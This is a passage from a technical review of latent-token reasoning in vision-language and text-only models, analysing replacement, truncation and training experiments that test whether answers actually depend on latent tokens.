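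The appropriate baseline, however, is lower than the 25% expected from random guessing. If a model ignores the donor, answers 70% of questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong letters, it would pick the donor's letter about 10% of the time. The observed rates are close to 10%, which suggests that the donor has no effect, but being below 25% isn't further evidence of this. Like a probe for the answer letter, the test would also miss visual evidence that isn't tied to a letter.

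In their last test, Guo and colleagues took the questions that a model answers correctly in normal use but misses when the latent format is disabled. They then let the model produce the opening and closing markers with nothing in between. The MVH and ILVR versions still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly, depending on the benchmark. Monet answered a smaller share, but after reinforcement learning it had only two such questions on each of two benchmarks, so its average of 43% is unreliable.

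The method also works on questions that aren't multiple choice. On TextVQA, where the model writes its own answer about text in an image, markers alone preserved 99.6% of MVH's gained questions before reinforcement learning and 92.7% after it.

This measure counts the questions the model gets right because of latent tokens, but not those it gets wrong because of them. The group's figures imply that disabling the whole latent format changes MVH's average accuracy by only 0.2 points after reinforcement learning, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. Before reinforcement learning, disabling it lowers average accuracy by 8.8 points. The markers therefore account for a substantial gain before reinforcement learning but almost no net gain after it.

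### What the boundary markers do

When Guo and colleagues set the markers' embeddings to zero and left the latent tokens in place, both versions of MVH and the first stage of ILVR kept opening new latent spans without ever finishing. On V\*, this happened in at least 97% of runs, and MVH before reinforcement learning produced about 300 times as many spans as usual. Guo and colleagues conclude that the markers have become learned signals for entering and leaving latent reasoning.

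Zeroed markers are as unfamiliar to the model as zeroed latent tokens, so the collapse alone would be weak evidence, but a further control strengthens the conclusion. On 57 questions from V\*, the group gave MVH a pair of markers with no latent tokens between them, then replaced the learned markers with other special tokens. Accuracy in the version before reinforcement learning fell from 79% to 2%, so other special tokens evidently could not substitute for the learned markers.

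Putting latent positions back between the unfamiliar markers restored much of the performance. So the positions can help, perhaps by providing extra steps or a recognisable format, even though their specific content hardly matters. Guo and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that latent tokens are useless.

Zeroing the markers barely affects the later stage of ILVR or either version of Monet. ILVR became less sensitive after its second stage of training, which loosens the requirement that latent tokens match image features. Mirage changed in the same way, with zeroing lowering its score by 62.6 points after stage one and 0.2 after stage two. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since Monet learns from another model's hidden states and never ties its latent tokens directly to image features. How often a model opens a span also matters, because zeroing a marker it seldom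 produces would change little.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether attention contributed. MVH and ILVR attend to fewer parts of the image while generating latent tokens than while writing the answer. For three versions that had shown the effect, they disabled the latent format and imposed the narrower attention pattern directly on the answer. This recovered 36% to 47% of the gained questions. An equally narrow pattern aimed at random places recovered 33% to 42%, and one aimed at the relevant region recovered 49% to 60%.

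The difference between the model's own pattern and the random one is within the margin of error, so it isn't clear that latent reasoning directs attention to the right place. Any disturbance could also produce part of the recovery, because the test includes only questions the model had missed, where a changed answer can raise the score but not lower it.

### Text-only models

Similar results from text-only models suggest that the image is not the only cause of bypass. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four language models with seven to eight billion parameters in the Coconut style and exchanged latent tokens between questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy changed by less than four points in every model. Exchanging written chains of thought in the same way lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points.

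This comparison is fairer than the one with CapImagine because it treats both kinds of reasoning the same way. Written reasoning may still have an unfair influence, since a chain from another question can name an option outright. The models were also trained on logic puzzles but tested on knowledge questions, where they may have had little use for latent reasoning.

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) studied a chess model with 14 billion parameters and four latent tokens, before and after reinforcement learning. It measured the share of legal moves over 100 positions.

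| Latent tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 48% | 58% |
| An average vector | 48% | 58% |
| Noise of matched length | 48% | 60% |
| None | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The results match those of the visual models. Neither version depends on the content of the latent tokens, and performance collapses only when they are replaced with zeros. In a repeat with 1,000 positions after reinforcement learning, removing the latent tokens reduced performance slightly but reliably, while replacing them with the average vector or noise still did not.

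Reinforcement learning nevertheless increased the share of legal moves. Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning mainly shaped the model's weights during training, and that the model does not use its latent tokens as a scratchpad. The experiment does not establish the first claim, because it had only one training run per version and no comparison model trained with dummy tokens, which might have improved just as much.

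Kshirsagar also discusses Switch, a latent-reasoning model for mathematics. Its developers took similar tests as evidence for the opposite conclusion, that the latent step contributes to the answer. Substituting zeros reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, removing the latent step lowered it by 19.0 points, and substituting noise of matched length lowered it by 9.5 points.

Part of the explanation is that the Switch experiment used only problems the model had already solved with latent reasoning. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and a changed answer could only lower it. The MMLU experiment shows how large this effect can be. In one of its models, exchanging latent tokens changed 17.9% of the answers, but accuracy only went from 60.9% to 61.0%, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. Up to 8.9% of all questions could have gone from right to wrong, which is almost 15% of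 those the model first answered correctly. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only those questions, accuracy could have fallen by almost 15 points.

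## Testing early and late positions separately

Replacing a whole latent span shows whether the answer depends on the span's content, but not whether early and late tokens contribute differently. Researchers have to alter only the saturated positions to find out whether those positions affect the answer. The closest published experiments vary the length of the span, overwrite a few positions or make the model answer early, but most don't record where the tokens become alike.

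### Longer and shorter spans in Render-of-Thought

Wang and colleagues ran their four-billion-parameter model with six fixed span lengths, and then let it end the span itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row shows the version they trained to answer immediately.

| Latent tokens | GSM8k-Aug | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| 32 | 37.8 | 30.4 |
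| 64 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| 128 | 34.6 | 33.0 |
| 256 | 32.1 | 31.2 |
| Length chosen by the model | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| None, separate model | 26.2 | 29.4 |

Wang and colleagues argue that a short span can't hold the reasoning and that a long one adds redundancy and noise. They suggest that MATH peaks later because its problems need more steps. If they are right, the model does most of its reasoning on GSM8k-Aug between the ninth token and the thirty-second, and the rest of a longer span is unnecessary.

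The scores for 8 and 16 tokens don't fit this well. An unfinished calculation should leave a model about as accurate as no calculation, yet 1.9% is far below 26.2%. The shortened span probably stops the model from answering properly. The replacement test in *CALR* supports this explanation, since a full-length span filled with one constant vector gave the same accuracy as the model's own tokens. Most of the rise in accuracy between 8 and 32 tokens therefore seems to come from the length of the span rather than its contents.

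Changing the token budget changes how many passes the model makes through its layers and the hidden state after which the program inserts the closing marker. The new length may also be unfamiliar to the model. On MATH, going from 32 to 64 tokens added 2.8 points, or 14 of the 500 problems, so later tokens may help on harder problems. The sweep can't show whether they help through their content, through extra computation or because the model is adapted to a length of 64. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure where the plateau begins in each problem, so a limit of 32 tokens could fall before it in one problem and well inside it in another.

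### When the model decides where to stop

In the run where the model chose when to stop, the span ended at the first step where the closing marker was the most probable next token. This run scored 3.9% on GSM8k-Aug, between the scores for 8 and 16 tokens, which would fit the model usually stopping too early. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to stopping both too early and too late, but don't report the lengths the model chose.

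Render-of-Thought's developers describe its unstable stopping as inherent to continuous reasoning, because hidden states "lack clear decision boundaries" between reasoning and stopping. Results from other models contradict this. Switch, the mathematics model described in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), gives its exit marker a probability close to 1 at every latent step, whether or not its eventual answer is right. Without a rule that sets a minimum number of steps, the latent span would end after the first one. In *LaTER* (2026), early latent states often project to empty strings or line breaks, but after more steps the top-ranked token is frequently a symbol that ends the reasoning or the text. A continuous state can evidently predict stopping with confidence, so the instability in Render-of-Thought more likely comes from how it was trained.

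Switch's developers conclude that the first latent step does the useful computation and that the remaining ones are merely ready to exit. A high exit probability is weak evidence that the later positions are idle, because a hidden state can favour the exit marker and still contain other information that the answer uses. *LaTER* also reports that, in a 14-billion-parameter model working on competition mathematics, the average entropy of the projected word distribution tended to rise over the latent span. If the model had reached a result and was only maintaining it, entropy would more plausibly stay flat or fall.

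### Two tokens in place of eight

In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, Xiao and colleagues varied the number of latent tokens for ReaLVR, which they had trained with eight. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to eight tokens, in percentage points.

| Latent tokens | HR-Bench-8K | MMVP | BLINK | MME-RealWorld | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | −0.7 | −4.0 | −4.4 | −3.0 |
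| 2 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.1 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 16 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +2.3 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 | −2.1 | −0.3 |

On average, two tokens raise accuracy by 2.7 points and eight raise it by 3.0. Unlike Render-of-Thought, ReaLVR can work with unfamiliar lengths, so a shorter span doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. But the effect varies by benchmark. Two tokens give the whole gain on BLINK, a third of it on HR-Bench-8K and none of it on MMVP, which tests fine visual distinctions. HR-Bench-8K is the only benchmark where accuracy climbs steadily up to eight tokens. Its accuracy differences are all multiples of half a point, which suggests it has about 200 questions, so its full gain of 3.0 points would be six more correct answers.

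The large gain from zero to two tokens also has two possible causes, the latent format and the tokens' content, because the model skips the span altogether when it has zero tokens. Guo and colleagues found that the boundary markers alone could preserve most of the questions that MVH gained from its latent format. Running ReaLVR with an empty span, and then with two dummy tokens, would show how much of its gain depends on the content.

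Xiao and colleagues also ranked ReaLVR's positions by how much attention they received from the answer, then replaced the highest-ranked ones. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.70 to 0.59 when they replaced all eight tokens in the span, so this drop measures the effect of the whole span rather than of selected positions.

A second experiment does separate positions, using pairs of images in which an edit changes the correct answer. The researchers kept the first image and its question, replaced some of its latent tokens with those from the other image, and left the rest fixed. They chose positions either at random or by a ranking that favoured those receiving more attention when the model was given the correct answer than when it was given the other image's answer. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model gave the other image's answer than in a control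 that reinserted the first image's own tokens.

| Positions replaced | LVR, ranked | LVR, random | ReaLVR, ranked | ReaLVR, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 23.6 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 35.2 | 21.5 |
| All 8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 |

Tokens from an unrelated image had almost no such effect, so the shift depends on what the inserted tokens contain. In ReaLVR, replacing one well-chosen position produces about a quarter of the full effect. Replacing a random position produces 3.1 points, less than the 5.9 expected if all eight positions contributed equally. Each doubling of the number of random positions more than doubles the effect, probably because the tokens left in place still support the original answer.

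If ten late tokens all hold the same result, overwriting one may change nothing, even though the answer depends on the group. Researchers testing a plateau therefore have to alter the saturated positions together. Xiao and colleagues ranked positions by attention and didn't report whether the influential ones came early or late in the span.

### Overwriting one step in text-only models

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* studies Coconut and CODI step by step, with six latent tokens, in versions based on GPT-2 and on models with one and four billion parameters. The researchers set one latent token to zero, let the model recompute the later ones, and measured the share of final answers that changed, which they call the flip rate.

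The flip rate varied with position, and in several models it peaked in the middle of the span. On GSM8K, the original version of GSM8k-Aug, several models changed 10% to 20% or more of their answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones.

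A peak in the middle agrees with an earlier analysis of CODI by Cywiński and colleagues, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise. On three-step arithmetic problems, the third and fifth latent tokens stored the first two intermediate results, and replacing activations confirmed that the model needed them. So at least one late position in these short spans stores a result that the model needs.

A low flip rate is harder to interpret because the model recomputes everything after the altered token and may repair the damage, and neighbouring tokens may hold the same information. To check that the result didn't depend on using zeros, the researchers compared six kinds of replacement on one CODI model, including averages and noise. The pattern across positions stayed similar, though weaker replacements changed fewer answers. The flip rate also counts wrong answers that became right, so a high rate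 shows that a token influences answers but not that it improves them.

#### When the answer becomes available

The same study ended the span after each step and recorded the first step at which the model answered correctly. On CommonsenseQA, if a model ever answered a question correctly, it usually did so within the first few steps. On GSM8K, the cumulative number of questions answered correctly often kept growing until the sixth step.

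This total can't fall, because a question stays in it even if the model later switches to a wrong answer. It can also rise when the model changes its answers at random. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guessed afresh at each of six steps would be right at least once on $1 - 0.8^6$, or about 74%, of the questions. Guessing would add less to the total on GSM8K, since a random number is rarely right, but the growth there still overstates how much a fixed longer span would help.

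The researchers traced how one step affects another by altering one step and measuring the change in the model's predicted answer at each later step. In models that reason in words, at least 60% of the measured influence ran between neighbouring steps. In the latent models, more of the influence skipped intermediate steps, and in Coconut it often ran from an early step straight to the last. A late token may therefore collect earlier results without adding a new step of reasoning, and removing it could still damage the answer.

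#### Two measures of commitment

A model might favour an answer before its hidden states stop representing the alternative. The researchers looked for this using yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that the model answered both ways when sampled repeatedly. At each latent step, they recorded the smaller of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which is 0.5 when the two are equal and close to 0 when one dominates.

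When they computed the score from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, it was low from the first step, so the output was already committed to one answer. When they used a probe to read the probabilities from the hidden state instead, the score stayed much higher until it dropped at the last step. They conclude that the output leans towards one answer early, while the representation keeps the alternative available until late.

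The second result is harder to accept than the first because a high score may reflect a weak probe. A probe that can't tell the answers apart assigns each about 50%, which gives the highest possible score. Also, unless the researchers added randomness to the latent steps, runs of the same question have identical latent tokens whether they end in "yes" or "no", so no probe could separate them. Still, the drop at the last step suggests that late positions keep changing in ways relevant to the answer. If so, an early commitment in the output isn't enough to show that the rest of the span is idle.

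### Ending the span early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut spans short and measured the smallest number of latent tokens at which the model gives the same answer as after the full span. They also measured the number after which that answer no longer changes. Both numbers were usually zero on the logic puzzles, while models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their steps.

The latent models did need some of their latent tokens on arithmetic, but perhaps only because their training always included those tokens. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, write out their reasoning or use latent tokens, depending on a control token. The table gives the advantage of latent reasoning over immediate answers on GSM8k-Aug, in percentage points.

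| Method and base model | Two separately trained models | One model using both modes |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | +16.3 | −0.3 |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | +5.6 | +0.9 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +25.4 | +5.9 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | +25.9 | −2.4 |

Most of the advantage disappears when one model is trained in both modes. Joint training may have weakened the latent mode as well as strengthening immediate answers, so the right-hand column could understate what latent tokens can do. Even so, the contrast shows that a drop after cutting a span doesn't prove the missing positions were necessary, because a model trained for the shorter span might do just as well.

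Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, measured ordinary accuracy after four, five and six latent steps. CODI on GPT-2 scored 36.6%, 41.2% and 42.1% on GSM8K. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, it scored 41.5%, 41.0% and 41.0%. The fifth step helped on GSM8K, the harder set, and the sixth added little. In Coconut on GPT-2, the fifth step raised accuracy on the easy MultiArith set from 41.7% to 70.0%. That increase looks more like the effect of an unfamiliar number of latent steps than of one more step of arithmetic.

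Chen and colleagues divide the latent span into three stages. The model first produces new candidate answers and intermediate results, then organises them, and finally revises its choice among them. They base this mainly on logic puzzles and a small Coconut model in which the projected candidates moved through the puzzle step by step. When they forced this model to commit to its top-ranked word partway through, the correct answer took much longer to emerge. A random change of similar size had little effect.

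Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the opposite on similar puzzles, where Coconut's first latent token already favoured the final answer. Training may explain the difference. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite work by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues in which models searched several paths in parallel if they were trained from scratch to use latent reasoning, but not if they were adapted from an existing language model. Most latent visual models are adapted, so the three stages may not apply to them.

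The final stage matters most for saturation. Among runs that reached an answer by the third step, Chen and colleagues found that later steps corrected some wrong answers and overturned some right ones, with little net gain. They also report that hidden states can keep changing substantially during this stage. Whether a span's hidden states are still changing doesn't reliably show whether it is making progress or has finished.

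They then tested convergence as a signal to stop. A small network estimated from recent hidden states how much further improvement was possible, and a control program used this estimate to set the number of steps for each problem. In other runs, the program used convergence instead, with the same average number of steps. Accuracy was 0.1 to 1.7 points lower with convergence in all six comparisons.

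In some models, stopping when the hidden states converged was still better than assigning the same average number of steps at random. For CODI on GPT-2, convergence reached 40.0% on GSM8K with an average of 4.37 steps, whereas giving a random 37% of the problems five steps and the rest four would score about 38.3%. For a one-billion-parameter model trained with SIM-CoT, convergence reached 53.4%, slightly below the 53.6% given by the same calculation. Settled states therefore sometimes indicate that further steps are unnecessary, but not reliably enough to count as proof.

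### How dummy tokens can help

The model runs a dummy token through every layer, as it does any other input. At each layer, the model can use the dummy position to attend to the question and earlier positions, and to compute and store a result for use in the answer. In a problem that requires both 10 × 3 and 5 × 8, the model could compute the first product at one dummy position and the second at another, then only have to add them when it answers.

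Dummy tokens add room for parallel work but no further depth. In a model with $L$ layers, information passes through at most $L$ of them on its way from the question to the next word, however many dummy tokens lie between. A latent token takes the output of the last layer and puts it back in at the first, so $K$ latent tokens allow a chain of

$$(K+1) \times L$$

layers. For the 12-layer version of GPT-2 with six latent tokens, that is 84 layers instead of 12. Latent tokens could therefore help most with long chains of dependent steps, provided that each vector passes on a useful intermediate result. If the model ignores what comes back in, only the parallel room remains.

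This is also why a similarity matrix, which usually compares last-layer states, isn't enough to dismiss saturated tokens. Two positions with nearly identical last-layer states may have different intermediate results in earlier layers, and answer tokens can attend to those results directly.

There is little evidence for this benefit in latent models. Switch lost only half as much accuracy from noise as from skipping the latent step. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* presents this as evidence that the step performs a specific computation. The result fits the opposite conclusion at least as well, because a step that still mostly works with random content can't depend much on its content. The extra pass could be helping, or skipping the step could disrupt the model.

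A fair test of dummy tokens also requires a model trained with them from the beginning, in the same positions as the latent tokens and on the same data. Kshirsagar's chess model did worse with padding tokens than with no latent tokens, but it had never learned to use padding.

### A test of the plateau itself

A decisive experiment would start by locating the plateau separately for each problem. One definition of its first position is

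$$m = \min\{t : \cos(z_s - \mu,\; z_K - \mu) \ge c \ \text{ for every } s \ge t\},$$

where $z_K$ is the last latent token, $\mu$ is the average latent token over many problems and $c$ is a threshold. The researchers would fix $c$ in advance, using ordinary text and dummy tokens as baselines, and count a span as saturated only if $m$ comes well before $K$. They would then make four changes:

1. Cut the span after position $m$ and let the model answer.
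2. Freeze the plateau by feeding in copies of $z_m$ at every later position, so that the span keeps its usual length.
3. Swap the late tokens for those of another problem with a different answer, keeping the question and the early tokens.
4. Retrain the model with a span that ends near the typical $m$, and train a second version that has dummy tokens at the later positions.

Freezing changes the late tokens least, because the copies closely resemble the tokens they replace. If accuracy still falls, the small differences between late tokens must matter. If it doesn't, what the late tokens have in common might still matter, and the swap tests this. The table lists the result expected under each account of what the late tokens do.

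| Late tokens | Cut | Freeze | Swap | Retrain shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a finished result | Little change, as $z_m$ also holds it | No change | Answers shift towards the other problem's | No loss |
| Continue the reasoning through small differences | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Answers shift or become wrong | Accuracy falls |
| Provide extra computation only | Accuracy falls | No change | No change | Accuracy falls, and dummy tokens restore it |
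| Provide a familiar length or prepare the closing marker | Accuracy falls, often through malformed answers | No change | No change | No loss |
| Contain an average target or accumulated errors | No change or a gain | No change or a gain | Little change | No loss or a gain |
| Play no part, because the model bypasses the whole span | No change | No change | No change | No loss, even without a span |

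A repeated update that settles at a fixed point could belong in the first row or the last, depending on whether the fixed point contains information about the problem and whether the answer depends on that information. Making the same changes at an earlier position, such as $m/2$, would help distinguish these cases. If freezing the span there also does no harm, the answer probably didn't depend on the early tokens. Swapping the early tokens while holding the late ones fixed would be a further check, since a result stored in the late tokens should survive the swap.

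The researchers should count both the answers that become right and those that become wrong, across all problems rather than only those the model first solved. Sample size limits how small an effect they could detect. If an intervention altered 10% of the answers on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, with equal numbers improving and worsening, the 95% margin of error on the change in accuracy would be about 1.7 points. For retraining, the researchers would need several runs per length, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by more than 1.7 points.

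For Render-of-Thought, the *CALR* result suggests that freezing and swapping would change little, so retraining would be the most informative step. If a version trained with 16 latent tokens reached about 37.8% on GSM8k-Aug, the current model's 11.4% with 16 tokens would be due to its training, and the other 16 positions would be unnecessary. If the retrained version stayed well below 37.8% but recovered with 16 added dummy tokens, the later positions would be contributing computation.

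## Training models to use their latent tokens

To test whether bypass is inherent in latent reasoning or results from training, researchers have changed the training data or the loss and repeated the replacement tests. In several of these experiments, the answers came to depend on the latent tokens, so bypass is avoidable. It is less clear whether training can also stop later tokens from converging, because few of the studies measured this.

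### Covering part of the image

Viveiros and colleagues blamed bypass on training data whose targets are mostly crops of an image the model can already see. They tested this by training LanteRn twice on the same questions, after removing the roughly 30% that a large model could answer without the image. One version received the true target embeddings at the latent positions, while the other received dummy tokens and had no loss on those positions. Both got 79% of new questions right, even though the first version still received the true targets during testing. Even perfect latent tokens didn't improve accuracy on this data, so a model could ignore them without doing worse.

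They then covered the relevant region of each input image, but still computed the targets from the original, uncovered region. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ordinary and covered images, with a separate model trained on each kind.

| Latent tokens | Ordinary images | Region covered |
|---|---|---|
| True targets | 79 | 75 |
| From an unrelated image | 78 | 61 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 |
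| Zeros | 80 | 59 |
| Dummy tokens, separately trained model | 79 | 59 |

Covering the region lowers the dummy-token model's score by 20 points, and supplying the true targets restores 16 of them. Viveiros and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to detail lost in compressing the region into a few vectors. The architecture and the loss were the same in both columns, so the data alone determined whether the model bypassed its latent tokens or depended on them.

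This experiment tests only whether a model can use good latent tokens. It can't test whether the model can produce them, because the input no longer contains the region they should describe.

### Rotating shapes

The second design gives the model everything it needs to produce the targets itself. Each puzzle shows two Tetris-like shapes, A and B, where B is a rotated copy of A. The model has to apply the same rotation to a third shape, C, and pick the result from four options. A helper image without colour demonstrates the rotation and supplies the target embeddings. In the sample Viveiros and colleagues print, the question also names the rotation in words, so the model only has to apply it. The file label in that sample suggests that the helper image shows C already rotated. If so, the true targets depict the correct option, and the model only has to find the option that matches them.

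Viveiros and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter LanteRn on 4,000 puzzles and tested it on 400 others.

| Latent tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| True targets | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| From another puzzle's helper image | 30% |
| Noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |
| Dummy tokens, separately trained model | 34% |
| Chance | 25% |

The model depends heavily on its latent tokens, since replacing the true targets with noise or zeros reduces its accuracy to chance. But with its own tokens it does no better than the other model did with dummy tokens, and it solves only 12 more puzzles out of 400 than it does with another puzzle's targets. Its tokens are also nearly identical from puzzle to puzzle, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. A model can therefore depend on latent tokens and still fail to produce good ones. LanteRn's poor tokens did no harm on ordinary images because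 it bypassed them, but on the puzzles they lowered its accuracy by more than 50 points.

The failure may still come from the training recipe. The puzzle model was trained with teacher forcing on a small data set, with no later stage of training on its own latent tokens.

### Supervising the model's own span

*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* adds such a stage. LVR's reinforcement learning has no loss that tells the model what its own latent tokens should contain. Xiao and colleagues designed ReaLVR to supply that loss, in four steps:

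1. The model generates a span of eight latent tokens from the image and question, feeding back its own hidden states. The training program keeps the information it needs to trace a loss back through all eight steps.
2. The program averages the embedded patches of the relevant region into one vector, $p^{+}$. It builds 16 comparison vectors $p^{-}$ in the same way from other examples. For each latent token $z_t$ it computes the margin $g_t = \cos(z_t, p^{+}) - \max \cos(z_t, p^{-})$, which is large when the token resembles the relevant region more than it resembles any of the others.
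3. After the span, the program inserts the correct answer and, in separate runs, wrong answers that the model gave when sampled. It measures how much attention each answer pays to each latent token. Call this $r_t^{+}$ for the correct answer and $r_t^{-}$ for the average wrong one.
4. Tokens that the correct answer attends to more strongly get more weight in the loss.

The weights and the loss are

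$$w_t = \frac{0.3}{8} + 0.7\,\max(0,\; r_t^{+} - r_t^{-}),$$

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{8} w_t \,\max(0,\; 0.5 - g_t).$$

Suppose a token has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the relevant region and 0.4 with the closest mismatched one. Its margin is 0.2, 0.3 short of the required 0.5. If the correct answer gives it 10% of its attention and the wrong answers give it 4%, its weight is $0.0375 + 0.7 \times 0.06 = 0.0795$, and it adds about 0.024 to the loss. The program treats the weights as constants when it updates the model. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by shifting attention away from a poor token instead of improving it.

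Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 60.4% for LVR to 63.7%. When Xiao and colleagues applied the loss to latent tokens saved from an earlier sampling run, so that it could not change how the model generates them, accuracy was 61.9%, the lowest of the variants they tried. This supports the idea that a model needs training on the span of latent tokens it generates itself.

All eight positions share the target $p^{+}$, so the loss does not push them to differ and might make them more alike. The mismatched regions instead discourage similarity between tokens produced for different images, and ReaLVR's tokens do respond far more strongly to image edits than LVR's do. Xiao and colleagues do not report how similar the positions within a ReaLVR span are, so ReaLVR's effect on saturation is unknown.

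#### Exchanging spans between two images

In their exchange test, Xiao and colleagues took the whole span from one image of an edited pair (the donor) and inserted it into the run on the other image. This raised the frequency of the donor's answer by 46.8 percentage points in ReaLVR and by 5.8 in LVR. For a one-word answer, the average shift in scores multiplies the odds of the donor's answer against the original one by about 2.4 in ReaLVR and about 1.1 in LVR.

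ReaLVR's latent tokens strongly influence its answers, even though it can usually manage without them. When the span is removed, the model can take the same information from the image, and its score falls by only 3.0 points on average. But in these tests the span contradicts the image, so the model has to rely on one of them, and it often gives the answer that fits the span.

#### Revising an answer

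ReaLVR also appears much better at detecting when an edit has changed the correct answer. For pairs in which the correct answer changed, the table shows the range of results across four kinds of edit. The last row covers pairs in which the correct answer stayed the same.

| Measure | No latent span | LVR | ReaLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image answered correctly | 74–76% | 77–79% | 83–85% |
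| Edited image answered correctly | 68–70% | 8–11% | 77–81% |
| Both answered correctly | 49–54% | 5–7% | 68–73% |
| Answer changed without reason | 11–13% | 3–8% | 5–6% |

The model without a latent span used the same base model, training examples and reward as the others in this stage. ReaLVR answers correctly on both images in a pair 18 to 20 percentage points more often than that model. LVR does far worse than either, although it does well on the original images.

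These results come from the two-turn conversations in which the first answer stays in view, so LVR's 8% to 11% may partly reflect copying that answer. MMVP shows each image of a similar-looking pair in a separate conversation. LVR scores 64.2% on it and ReaLVR 72.0%, a gap of 7.8 points, compared with more than 60 in the two-turn conversations. The exchange test is better evidence about the latent tokens because its two spans come from independent runs.

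A further comparison separates two parts of the method. Xiao and colleagues trained four versions with the same total weight on the latent loss.

| Weight of each position | Mismatched images in the loss | Average accuracy | Both images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | No | 61.5% | 22.4% |
| By attention | No | 62.2% | 36.8% |
| Equal | Yes | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| By attention | Yes | 63.6% | 59.2% |

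Both parts help, and they help more together. Average accuracy varies by only 2.1 points across the four versions, while success on the edited pairs varies by 36.8 points. The last version's 59.2% success rate is also about 11 points below the main model's average, although their benchmark accuracy is almost the same. A developer who tracked only benchmark accuracy would miss most of these differences.

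### Removing every other route to the answer

A stricter remedy is to remove the image before the model answers. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* does this in CVRR, a model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The image and question first pass through 20 layers, by which point the hidden states at the positions of the question's words contain much of the image's information. CVRR runs these states through the next layer four times, each time letting them attend to the same image states. It then deletes all the image states, and the remaining layers generate the answer from the final question states alone.

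CVRR resembles a recurrent-depth model more than a latent span, because each step overwrites the question states. It scores 81.2% on V\*, compared with 79.6% for the base model with full access to the image, so its restricted access to the image does not lower its accuracy there.

The researchers also retrained six earlier latent models, including LVR and Monet, so that their answers could no longer use the image directly. None scored above 39.8% on V\*. CVRR gets 37.2% when it is trained with no visual input, so the latent tokens of the earlier models passed on almost no visual information. However, the comparison favours CVRR because it keeps one vector for every token of the question, taken from a pretrained model that has already combined the question with the image. The other models had to learn to put all the visual information into their latent tokens.

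Replacing CVRR's final states with those of an example that has a different answer lowers accuracy on V\* from 81.2% to 14.0%. A test on MMVP shows that this dependence is built in. MMVP pairs images that share a two-option question but have opposite answers. Swapping the final states within each pair lowers accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%, which is exactly 100 minus 73.3. This result was almost guaranteed because, once the image is gone, running the model with the other image's states is the same computation as running it normally on the other image.

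Whether the repeated steps do useful work is a more open question.

| Version of CVRR | V\* | MMVP pairs, both correct |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 75.4% | 22.7% |
| Two steps | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| Four steps | 81.2% | 52.7% |
| Four steps, image unavailable after the first | 69.1% | 18.0% |
| Four steps, repeated layer left untrained | 76.4% | 32.7% |

The last two rows show that repetition helps mainly when the model can look at the image again and has been trained to use it. Most of the improvement on MMVP comes with the second step. Some of that gain must come from training, because the one-step version uses only frozen layers. The third and fourth steps together add 2.7 points on V\*, about five questions, and 2.0 on MMVP.

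The paper reports average cosine similarities of 0.37 and 0.35 between consecutive steps, but these compare maps of which image regions affect the answer, not the hidden states themselves. Each update mixes the old state with a new one, so consecutive hidden states could be very similar even if the influential regions change.

### Answering without the question

Wei and colleagues applied a related idea to rendered solutions. Their model, CALR, has to produce latent tokens from which a second model can work out the answer without the question. A separate text-recognition decoder also has to recover the written solution from these tokens. In the best-performing version, CALR answers from both the question and the latent tokens, but during training it often has to answer with the question hidden.

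Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder turns a picture of the solution into 256 vectors, and a small network condenses these into 32, giving more of them to the denser parts of the page. The second model learns to answer from these 32 vectors and is then frozen. In the second stage, CALR learns to generate its own 32 latent tokens from the question, first all at once and later in four blocks of eight. A reader must be able to recover each part of the solution from its corresponding block.

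This recipe avoids a limitation of Render-of-Thought, whose span seems too short to cover the whole rendered line. The decoder reproduced reference solutions on GSM8k-Aug from CALR's 32 condensed vectors with 99.1% character-level similarity. Thirty-two vectors can therefore hold a complete arithmetic solution if a network learns to encode it in them.

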